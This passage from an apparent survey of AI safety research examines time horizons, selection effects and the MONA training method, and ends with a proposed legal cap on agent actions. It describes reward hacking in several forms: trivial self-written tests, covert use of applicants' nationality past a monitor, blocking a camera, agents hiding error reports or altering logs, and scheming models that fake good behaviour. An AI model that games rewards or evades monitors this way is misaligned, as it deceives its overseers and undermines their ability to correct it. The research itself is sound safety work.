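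### Damage within the deadline

An agent whose goal is to have the largest possible bank balance at midnight has no reason to consider what happens afterwards. It could borrow at any interest rate as long as the first payment is due the next day, sell its owner's house for half its value, and empty other people's accounts. The proposal's defenders can reply that they expected damage and claimed only that it probably wouldn't end the world. But the deadline only limits how long the agent pursues its goal. The damage may last much longer, since a family that loses its savings may need decades to replace them.

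Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues that as an agent's time horizon shrinks, the agent gets worse before it becomes harmless. An agent with exactly the right goals would do best with no time limit. With a ten-year horizon, it may use up resources that people will need in the eleventh year, and with a one-year horizon, it has even less reason to save anything. Shortening the horizon further helps only once the agent has too little time to do much harm. How short that is depends on the agent's ability. A one-day horizon rules out a bank raid that takes the agent a week to prepare, but not one that takes it an hour. Demski considers even a horizon of seconds risky for an extremely capable system.

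So designers can't pick a safe deadline without estimating the worst thing the agent could do in the time available. To do that, they need to know what the agent is capable of and judge which outcomes would be bad. This value judgement is easier than weighting every variable in the world, since they only have to recognise the disasters. But they have to repeat the estimate whenever the agent becomes more capable.

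The wording of the original goal causes another problem. "Then maximise the probability of shutting yourself off" tells the agent to change its goal after a day, and the new goal has no deadline. If the new goal includes staying off, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it, and killing everybody would reliably do that. The proposal's defenders answer that they meant only that no reward counts after the first day. Designers can fix the problem by leaving out the second goal and having something outside the agent, such as Holtman's interlock, switch the agent off.

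An agent whose goal limits how much it produces still needs a time limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it counted correctly. If a first count leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake and a second count halves that chance, counting again raises the probability of success by one in two million. An agent with no other goal has reason to pursue even this tiny gain, so it may keep acquiring resources to check its work. "Fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible" has the same flaw, because the agent can deliver the milk and then spend forever making sure it did. Changing the goal to "fetch a quart of milk in the next ten minutes" fixes this, because nothing the agent does after the deadline can affect whether it succeeded.

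### Today's agent and tomorrow's

The owner of a successful one-day agent will probably start another one tomorrow. Suppose each day's agent can set up a trade that costs it 1 and gives the next day's agent 3. Its own return for the day is then

| | Yesterday's agent invested | Yesterday's agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Today's agent invests | 2 | −1 |
| Today's agent does not invest | 3 | 0 |

Today's agent earns 1 more by not investing, whatever yesterday's agent did. Tomorrow's agent can't reward or punish it, because today's agent doesn't count anything it receives after today. If every agent reasons this way, they all earn 0, whereas if every agent invested, the first would earn −1 and each later one would earn 2.

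Now suppose a developer tests many designs, running each for 100 days in its own account, and keeps the ones with the highest average daily return. A design that never invests averages 0. A design that always invests earns 99 × 2 − 1 = 197, an average of 1.97, so the developer keeps it, even though the developer measured only single-day returns and nobody asked for long-term planning. The winning design may just have a habit of setting up trades that pay off the next day, without knowing that it has successors.

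An agent may also decide to invest if it is sure that all the daily agents choose alike. It could then regard its own choice as settling theirs and prefer 2 a day to 0. But if it sees that yesterday's agent invested, it can take the 3 and invest nothing. Whether a rational agent would do so depends on a disputed question in decision theory. The argument from selection holds whichever way that question is answered.

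This result depends on each design inheriting its own investments. If the developer instead assigns agents to accounts at random every morning, and a fraction p of the agents invest, an investor's expected payoff is 3p − 1 and a non-investor's is 3p. Non-investors have the higher expected payoff by 1 for any value of p, so selection favors them.

### An experiment with short-sighted learners

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether selection has this effect. Their motivating example was a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive didn't exist. A short-sighted learner should not act on the incentive to change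 its users, because the benefit comes only later.

They say that scoring every possible strategy and side effect is intractable in real settings. But they argue that removing a learner's interest in later results could rule out a whole class of strategies without anyone having to list them. This is close to the weak claim for scope limits.

In Krueger and colleagues' main test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1, and every reward also includes a constant −½. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting earns ½ for one step. The agent's policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. The agents were trained with a discount factor of 0, which gives future rewards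 no weight. The intended behavior was to defect, and under ordinary training the agents almost always did.

Then they added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The reward and the discount factor stayed the same, and selection used only each learner's latest reward. Yet with large populations and frequent selection, the agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves.

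Selection had this effect even when it came after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperators, each earning 0. When one defects, it earns ½, so the algorithm copies it over another learner. At the next step, the copy earns ½ because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original falls to −½ and is overwritten. Defectors keep replacing one another, so cooperation survives. A learner's latest reward carries information about its earlier behavior, since an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating at the previous step.

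A longer time horizon can also produce cooperation by itself. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that maximised total reward over a set number of steps, cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one.

A companion test used prediction instead of action. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for both. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying at the next step, making it easy to predict. Moving a guess from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error on that number. Ordinary training kept the guesses near zero, while population-based training often pushed them up, which worsened the current score but improved later ones.

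Even without selection, a short-sighted algorithm could fail. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. With a discount factor of 0 and a random move one time in ten, 10 out of 30 Q-learning agents failed by learning to cooperate most of the time. Their estimates for the two actions stayed close together, at about −0.07. After a run of cooperation, a few defections made defecting look better, so the agent switched to it, but the losses that followed soon made it look worse again. The failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But they had chosen the starting conditions to produce these failures, and without such a start the agents always learned to defect.

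Their remedy was context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investments benefit another learner, as in the daily shuffle of bank accounts. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most cases, though ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the 30 Q-learning agents learned to cooperate regularly when swapped.

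The remedy failed in a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a topic increased a user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests shifted further and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and swapping had no noticeable effect on it. Krueger and colleagues thought swapping was unsuitable here because each copy of the environment develops a different audience, and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

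These systems are very small, and their designers built the recommender so that it could shift its users, so the experiments don't show how often a large model would behave like this. They do show that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior, because the rest of the training procedure also matters. A company that keeps whichever version of its agent performs best over a quarter is selecting for quarterly results, whatever horizon it set in the code.

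A more recent test supports the unsurprising half of this result. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to choose actions under different rewards. Models rewarded for immediate progress, with a discount factor of 0, behaved most like a short-sighted rule, while models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like an optimal long-range planner. The test varied the reward but did not add a round of selection, so it bears on Krueger and colleagues' ordinary learners but not on population-based training.

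### Would short-term AI be enough?

Even a reliable short horizon is of little use if long-term agents outcompete short-term ones. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that long-term agents might not have this advantage. They count writing a program or designing a bridge as short-term work, because someone can judge the product on its merits. Running a company for a decade is long-term work, since nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until its results are known. They expected AI to surpass people at much of the short-term work. In their view, the competition that matters is between a long-term AI and people who have short-term AIs to help them.

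Barak and Edelman are optimistic mainly because greater intelligence may help less over long periods. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but for a day several months away neither does much better than the seasonal average. If business and politics are similarly chaotic, an AI would have a large advantage over humans as an engineer but only a small one as a chief executive. They also cite Swedish army tests in which chief executives and politicians scored lower than people in some professions with shorter-term tasks.

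The evidence from the army tests is weak. Their critics pointed out that leadership draws on abilities such tests don't measure, and the scores of human executives provide little evidence about a system far outside the human range. The argument from chaos is better, but chaos limits detailed prediction more than it limits planning. Someone who can't predict next year's share prices can still see that money, allies and spare capacity will be useful then.

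Barak and Edelman also argued that powerful systems would be trained on short-term objectives and would normally not acquire long-term goals. If each step of a task carries a 10% risk of an irrecoverable mistake, an untrained agent gets through ten steps 35% of the time but through fifty steps only about 0.5% of the time, so rewarding only the final result of a long task gives it almost nothing to learn from. As an example of short-term training, they cited GPT-3, an early large language model. Repeating "blah" forever would make its output easy to predict after a few bad predictions at the start, but GPT-3 doesn't do this because its training scored each prediction separately.

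GPT-3 is a favorable case, however, because it learned from text people had already written, so its predictions could not change what it had to predict next. Krueger and colleagues' learners did affect their own future inputs. So does an agent that writes the tests for its next piece of code, another of Barak and Edelman's examples.

Training practice has also moved towards longer horizons. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), language agents that learn from automatically checkable rewards typically receive them only at the end of an episode, with a discount factor of 1, so a reward fifty steps away counts as much as an immediate one. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains an agent to buy stock for a simulated business, where a short horizon is a fault that needs fixing. The agent buys on 5 to 30 mornings and earns a reward only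 if the business finishes the quarter with more profit than a reference run. In its worst test quarter, the untrained model misread the effect of a single onion order and then left customers 441 kg short over two days. Training hardly changed how often the model's reasoning recognised the effects of running out (84.7% before, 85.6% after), but the trained model kept its commitments to protect customers more consistently.

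One critic of Barak and Edelman described how developers might lengthen agents' horizons unintentionally. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for how well its software appears to work this week. The agent can get more reward by hiding error reports or altering the logs. The company discovers this a month later, labels it as bad behavior and adds it to the training data. The agent may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to care about what the company will find in a month. If 95% of candidate agents have short-term goals and tamper whenever that increases this week's reward, while 5% have long-term goals and don't tamper, this correction favors the 5%. The critic guessed there was about a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using much the same methods.

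Barak and Edelman's side replied that this would happen only if companies ignored a known danger. An agent that falsifies its results hurts the firm that uses it, much as a dishonest employee would, and firms spend money to prevent fraud. This is persuasive for failures that the firm eventually notices and suffers from. It is less so if the corrected agent appears honest for years and the harm eventually falls on everyone else, as the critics expected. Even a modest advantage, equal to 50% more computing power, might persuade most firms to use long-term agents unless regulators or shared norms discouraged it.

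### Goals that reach past the episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a related danger in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period whose results training directly pressures a model to care about. A model whose goals extend beyond that period might seek high reward during it because high reward makes developers more likely to keep the model, or others with similar values, and makes the model more likely to have power later.

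A model with long-term goals can pass any test that looks only at the reward within an episode. An agent that cares about today's balance and an agent that wants control of the bank in ten years may both make as much money as they can today. The short episode then limits what training rewards but not what the model wants, so the deadline no longer limits the model's incentives.

Training doesn't directly reward goals that extend beyond the episode. If a model's reward depends on what happens in the month after each action, training can't penalise it for ignoring later effects, and a model that cares about the distant future will score badly unless it still pursues reward within the month. Carlsmith points out that this argument applies equally to five-minute and year-long episodes. He still suspects that longer episodes make long-term goals somewhat more likely, because they give a model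 practice at reasoning about distant consequences, but he calls part of this intuition hazy and doesn't claim to have justified it.

He is more worried about short episodes used to train a model for long-term results. A company that wants higher profits next year can't wait a year to score each action, so it may reward the actions that an assessor expects to raise next year's profits. If the training works as intended, the model will pursue results next year even though the episode lasted ten minutes. The assessor's forecasts are also less precise than real outcomes, and may not distinguish a model that pursues the company's success from one that does so no matter how much it harms the company's neighbours.

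Even careful developers have reasons to train an AI to care about what happens after its task ends. A company that trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help with a bomb that will go off in ten years, even though the conversation ends in ten minutes. A chatbot that cared only about those ten minutes would have no objection of its own to the bomb.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that a short-horizon system could do much of the work people want from a long-horizon one. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. You ask an AI for the next step, reward it straight away if the step looks good, and repeat this as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the immediate reward and isn't powerful enough to seize it. If you can recognise good steps that you couldn't have thought of yourself, its best strategy is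 to suggest them. If it fools you, you are more likely to get a plan that looks good but doesn't work than a plan for taking over the world.

He lists several reasons why this might not be enough. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check, developers may not be able to control which goals a model acquires, and training a long-term agent directly may work better. Someone could also turn the short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term one with little effort. Like BoMAI's operator, the person who gives the rewards can only reward what looks right, in this case what looks legal and ethical.

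## Training that rewards only the next step

The adviser in Carlsmith's example is rewarded as soon as a person likes the step it suggests. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a training method around a similar arrangement and tried it on small tasks. In *MONA*, they call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, because the training is short-sighted but whoever approves each step is supposed to look ahead.

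MONA is a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. A single-step hack needs only one bad action, such as flattering a user to get a good rating. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that would not earn the reward on their own. For example, a bookkeeping agent might persuade an auditor to check only invoices above £1,000, and then file hundreds of false invoices for £900 each.

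Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues also considered effect limits, such as keeping an agent in a well-understood environment or forbidding its riskier actions. They think these work for games and for managing a data centre, but expect them to be inadequate for a general-purpose agent, because there are usually many ways to bring about any outcome and it is hard to restrict all of them safely. MONA is an incentive limit. The bookkeeping agent can still talk to the auditor, but training no longer rewards it for what the conversation makes possible later.

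### The two objectives

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

where s is the state of the environment, r is the reward, E stands for the expected value and γ is the discount factor. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds one new term:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model.

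Suppose that persuading the auditor gives the bookkeeping agent no reward now but adds 5 to its later rewards, while entering today's invoices gives it 1 now and adds nothing later. With γ = 1, ordinary training reinforces persuading the auditor, because its total reward is 5 and the total for entering the invoices is 1. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no point in changing the audit might give persuading the auditor an approval of 0 and entering the invoices an approval of 1. Entering the invoices then has the higher total, 2 against 0, even if the overseer has no idea that fraud would have followed from changing the audit. But if the agent convinces the overseer that the new audit rule would save everyone time, and the overseer raises the approval for persuading the auditor to 3, the agent learns to do that instead.

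Theorem 3.1 of the paper describes this difference in terms of control incentives. An ordinary agent choosing an action has a control incentive over every state and reward from then until the end of the episode. A MONA agent has one only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof traces paths through a causal diagram. Under ordinary training, a path leads from the action through each later state to a later reward that counts towards the agent's score. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the choice of this action, so no path through a later state leads to anything the agent is trying to increase.

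Even if the theorem holds, the agent has a reason to mislead the overseer about what its action will lead to, much as BoMAI has a reason to mislead its operator. The theorem also covers only incentives, and an agent can stumble into a hack without an incentive to look for one. If the step that prepares a hack happens to earn a high reward by itself, a short-sighted agent will take it and may then easily find the rest of the hack. Farquhar and colleagues say they therefore can't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones an agent has searched for, because it is hard to arrive by chance at a long plan that looks good but is actually bad.

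### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In all three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same feedback on each step. The methods differed in whether later rewards also counted in favor of earlier actions.

The coding experiment represents a developer who relies on an AI to help check its own work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. A second copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but was not asked to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

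After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

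A trivial test can be correct, so it isn't obvious why MONA avoided trivial tests. In a 2025 interview for AXRP, David Lindner, one of the MONA authors, said the grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions. He thought this was probably the main reason, but said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The grader can't explain why the two methods had different results, because both used it. But MONA only removed the reward for making the second step easy, so something else had to favor good tests, and here it was probably the grader's rough standard for a good test.

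In the loan experiment, the model summarised a fictional application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

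0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Under ordinary training, the model's score rose above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, so it must have been using nationality covertly. Under MONA, its score stayed at about 0.4 and changing the nationality had little effect. The researchers ran each method five times.

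This doesn't establish that the monitor caused the concealment. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, and it still used the information covertly. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before they trained it. MONA's good result may also depend partly on how hard they trained the model. A summary could contain accidental traces of nationality, and the model would earn more in the second step by picking them up. Lindner told AXRP that stronger training might teach it to do so, though he was unsure.

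The last experiment, Camera Dropbox, is simple enough to work out by hand. An agent on a four-by-four grid has 50 steps in which to push a box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then get both boxes into the hole unseen. Each box earns 1 and each step costs 0.01. If the intended route takes 8 steps and the exploit takes 20, the totals are:

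| Behavior | Reward the agent receives | Reward the designers had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| One box in the hole | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
| Block the camera, then two boxes | 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 | 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

Even if the exploit took all 50 steps, it would earn 1.50, which is more than any honest route can.

To produce the approval, the researchers worked out the best behavior according to the right-hand column and scored each step by how well that behavior would do from there. If the agent is five steps from finishing, a move in the right direction leaves four steps and gets an approval of about 0.96, while a detour towards the camera leaves six and gets about 0.94. An agent that looks only one step ahead picks the higher approval and so heads for the hole.

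With accurate approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent blocked the camera more often, because it began to count the reward from the second box. With noisy approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the exploit. In a harder version, blocking the camera took up to three boxes, so the agent could plan further ahead before it began to cheat. Designers could set a safe horizon if they knew how many steps the shortest exploit takes, but Farquhar and colleagues say that designers won't know this in practice.

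The team also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop blocking it. This is evidence that MONA removes the reward for cheating and doesn't just keep an agent from discovering how to cheat.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up to this experiment, reports results from the original team's released data for a neural-network version of the agent. Ordinary training ended with the exploit in 91.5% of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7%, while MONA ended with no exploits and the intended behavior in 99.9%. These figures confirm the team's published results, but they don't come from a new training run.

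Heath then replaced the perfect approval with an estimate learned from examples. One small model predicted how likely a step was to belong to the intended behavior, another predicted how likely it was to belong to the exploit, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run the agent never used the exploit, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything cannot cheat, so the pilot doesn't show whether MONA works when the approval is only an estimate.

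### When the approval comes from outcomes

An overseer could try to improve the approval by finding out what a step leads to. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the loan decision but did not learn, and used the result of that decision as the approval for the summary. The exploit came back, because the model in training learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality without detecting that it was doing so.

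Training was as short-sighted as before, and each summary earned its full reward immediately. But the diagram now had a path from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to the approval, which counted toward the reward. The theorem assumes there is no such path. As with Krueger and colleagues' learners, a discount factor of 0 did not determine what the agent would learn.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the step would help her finish the task herself. This rules out plans that she could recognise as good but couldn't carry out. She can allow for those plans by instead judging how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second method to be the right choice in many cases.

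If the overseer uses a prediction market for the forecast, she can approve more ambitious plans, but some of the risk returns. Traders in the loan experiment might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. Simulating the outcome is riskier still. The riskiest option is to wait for the real outcome and pass the final reward back to each step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

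### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that an overseer who is good enough to train a capable agent will face the same problem just by thinking ahead. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor scores each paragraph by how much it will help the book become a bestseller. To score the opening, she has to imagine the rest. If the AI is planning to include pro-AI propaganda, she may imagine that too, find it persuasive and give the opening a higher score. Her score then reinforces a plan to manipulate her, even though the AI received its whole reward after one paragraph.

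The supervisor might be safe if she couldn't imagine the later chapters in enough detail to be affected by them. Ngo doubted that such a supervisor could train an agent to do anything difficult. To teach an AI to build a rocket, for example, she would have to recognise that it is making the right bolts months before anyone fits them. He thought it unlikely that her forecasts would be detailed enough to judge the bolts but too vague for the propaganda to affect her.

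He also made a mathematical point. Let M(s, a) be any approval score for taking action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. Now give an ordinary, far-sighted agent the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

The long-term value of each action under the reward R is exactly its approval score M, so the best far-sighted agent makes the same choices as one that maximizes M at each step. Every approval score therefore has a long-term reward that leads to the same behavior, at least when the agent can't tamper with its training. If a short-sighted scheme is safe, its safety must come from how the scores are produced.

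A result in the MONA paper illustrates this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. They offer this as evidence that MONA can be competent. But in Camera Dropbox the original reward is faulty and the optimal policy is to block the camera, so MONA with this approval would learn to block it.

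Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed with Ngo that short-sighted training need not produce an agent that thinks only about the short term. But he argued that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in a long-term reward. If a reward for collecting berries is slightly wrong, the best plan may be to take over the world and collect all of them. A supervisor who scores individual actions would see the agent trying to take over and disapprove. Ngo replied that a supervisor who notices this can also penalise it under an ordinary reward.

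The loan experiment gives Shah some support on this point. Both methods used the same monitor, but only ordinary training produced a model that got past it. Under a long-term reward, an agent gains by finding whatever the supervisor fails to notice. However, the monitor did not forecast outcomes, and Ngo was worried about supervisors who forecast them in detail.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put the novel example to Lindner, who agreed that a manipulative plan could be the best one even under MONA. Lindner thought training was much less likely to find it, because each step towards it would have to look good enough to earn approval. Filan answered with an AI chemist that happens to make a compound that leaves its supervisor slightly woozy and content. The supervisor foresees that she will like the next batch, counts this in favor of the current one, and so encourages the AI to make each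 batch a little stronger. Lindner had no argument against this and said that the outcome reward was leaking into the approval.

Lindner and Filan narrowed the problem down to a supervisor who can foresee the high score but not the trick behind it. If she doesn't foresee the score, she won't reward the preparation for it, and if she also foresees the trick, she will object. Lindner thought this combination of foreseeing the score but not the trick was unlikely, apart from cases such as prediction markets. In Filan's other example, an AI might set up a company, and the supervisor might correctly expect it to make money without being able to tell how. Investors are often in this position, so the combination seems fairly ordinary.

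### What the method costs

Ngo's other complaint was that approval makes training much harder. When an agent sends an email, an ordinary supervisor can wait for the reply before deciding whether the email was good, but a MONA overseer has to judge it immediately. He estimated that having to judge each of AlphaGo's moves, instead of rewarding wins, would have delayed the program by years or decades.

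MONA discourages strategies that nobody understands, including very good ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and illustrate it with AlphaGo. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but later proved to be brilliant. They say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because an overseer would not have seen the point of it. The drawback did no harm in the coding experiment, where the measured reward was faulty and the model wrote better programs under MONA. In Go, the reward for winning is exactly right, so discouraging such moves would make the program play worse.

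Nobody has measured how much performance MONA loses in a realistic setting. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval comes from an expert's value function, MONA does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. Lindner expects it to do considerably better, because he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner called this a great experiment and told AXRP that the project had mainly hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them.

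The steps must also be short enough to judge, because MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits within a single step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The length penalty was partly meant to discourage this. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a research agent, that might mean letting it work for an hour instead of a day before somebody judges its approach.

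As with a deadline, choosing a step length means judging the worst the agent could do in that time. Farquhar and colleagues say that the limit on step length may be severe for strongly superhuman systems, but that how severe is uncertain. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, which they thought too weak to need it. They advised developers to monitor those systems more closely instead.

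### Approval and the strong claim

The Camera Dropbox experiment included a version with a short horizon and no approval, which is the closest MONA comes to a limit without value judgements. With a very short horizon, the agent could not learn the task. By Shah's standard for impact measures, this limit was objective and safe but not useful. A longer horizon let the agent finish the task without approval, but the designers had to know which behavior was the exploit in order to set a horizon too short for it.

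Approval made the one-step agent useful, and that approval came from a reward in which the designers had explicitly counted the second box as bad. In the coding and loan experiments, the graders likewise applied somebody's view of what makes a good test or a fair summary. MONA therefore doesn't support the strong claim. The short horizon removes the agent's own reasons for planning ahead, and human judgement of the future has to replace them.

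The weak claim has more support. The graders in the coding and loan experiments judged one step at a time by a narrow standard and did not need to recognise the hack. Judging steps this way is far easier than assigning weights to everything an agent might change, and it was enough to prevent multi-step hacks in these small tasks.

However, the experiments measured whether agents exploited a faulty reward, and none measured total impact. Suppose a water company uses MONA to train an agent that plans new reservoirs. The agent proposes a survey, then a drainage channel, then a dam, and an engineer approves each step because it will improve the water supply. The agent has deceived nobody and the reservoir works, but the channel has drained a marsh where rare birds nested. An impact measure that gave weight to the marsh would have penalised the plan, whereas under MONA the agent loses approval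 only if the engineer thinks of the birds.

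## A legal cap on autonomous actions

The engineer in the reservoir example approves every step. A law could require less by capping how many actions an agent may take before a person must review its work. The IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami (2025) proposes such a law in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*. He intends it to prevent human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes, not smaller harms.

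He offers the cap as an alternative to impact measures, which he thinks work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because calculating them requires observing the state of the world. Nobody can observe all of it, and nobody knows which parts would warn of a catastrophe. Actions are easier to track because designers choose which ones an agent can take, and the agent can record each one.

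Osogami also thinks limits on computing power are not enough. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But an agent can gain ability while it runs, by searching through possible plans, and that computation is hard to measure. The agent may save the results of one search for the next, or retrain itself to do in one step what once took a long search. He would keep limits on training compute as part of a wider set of rules.

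### From T − 1 actions to T

In its simplest form, the rule lets an agent take T actions in a row without a human once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low existential risk. If agents of some type have a good record with up to 1,000 actions, the regulator may allow 1,001. An agent that hasn't finished by then can consult a person and continue under supervision. If the longer runs also go well for some time, the regulator can raise the limit again.

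The argument for the rule assumes that a sequence of T − 1 actions leaves the world in a safe state and that no single action taken from a safe state causes a catastrophe. If both assumptions hold, action T won't cause a catastrophe. It could still leave the world less safe than before, so the regulator needs new evidence before allowing action T + 1.

Checking the first assumption requires examining the state of the world, which the cap was meant to avoid. Suppose a farm's irrigation agent opens a valve 1,000 times in a summer and the crops are healthy. If the well is now almost dry, the next opening may empty it, and investigators can't tell this from a log of valve openings. They can measure the water afterwards and take their time, whereas an impact measure needs the information while the agent is planning. But they still have to realise that the water level matters.

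Osogami suggests that developers or deployers file an AI agent's action space, autonomy limit and safety evidence with a regulator. For an agent that handles refunds at an online shop, the action space might be looking up an order, writing to a customer and refunding up to £50. The autonomy limit might be 40 actions, not counting look-ups. The safety evidence would be test results and records from runs of up to 39 counted actions. Each type of agent would have its own limit, so one that controls machinery could get a much lower limit than one that makes pictures.

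The agent could keep its own count and shut down at the limit. Osogami suggests penalising companies that break the rules and building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or switches itself off. The cap limits the agent's effects rather than its goal, so an agent allowed 40 actions may still have a goal that takes years to reach.

### What short sequences reveal about longer ones

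Suppose an agent has 100 permitted actions. It can carry out 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ different sequences of ten actions. A company that has recorded a billion different ten-action runs, all harmless, has seen one in every hundred billion of these sequences. Allowing an eleventh action adds 10²² more sequences, a hundred times as many, and nobody has tried any of them.

The problem is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest, because most of the sequences are nonsense that no agent would choose, such as looking up the same order ten times, and the evidence only has to cover what agents are likely to do. But a capable agent plans with its limit in mind. In the Camera Dropbox example, the honest route took 8 steps and the exploit took 20. With a limit of 19, the agent would put one box in the hole every time, and nobody could tell from its clean record what it would do with a limit of 20.

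Harmless runs are also weak evidence about rare disasters. After n independent runs without a disaster, the usual 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster per run is about 3/n. A million clean runs therefore can't rule out a three-in-a-million chance of human extinction per run, which is far too high if agents make a million runs a day. Osogami, discussing a different scheme that would judge agents by their average behavior, thinks such averages may be unsuitable for events with tiny probabilities and enormous harm.

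He also gives a more formal version of the rule. Let g(z) be an unknown score for how dangerous a sequence z is, with z acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. Let d(z, z′) be the distance between two sequences, by some measure of similarity. The assumption is that danger can't change faster than distance:

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

If a known sequence scores −ε or less, every sequence within distance ε of it must score 0 or less, so those sequences are acceptable too. The regulator would choose the known sequences, the distance measure and ε. In one of Osogami's examples, the known sequences are those of up to 1,000 actions, the distance is the difference in length, and ε is 1.

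This distance is 0 between any two sequences of the same length, so the assumption gives them the same danger score, and ten web searches would be as dangerous as ten bank transfers. A distance that compares the actions themselves avoids this, but then each known sequence covers very few others. Suppose two sequences are close if inserting one action into the first produces the second. A sequence of ten actions is then close to only 1,090 of the 10²² sequences of eleven, so the regulator would need at least 9 × 10¹⁸ safe sequences of ten to cover them all.

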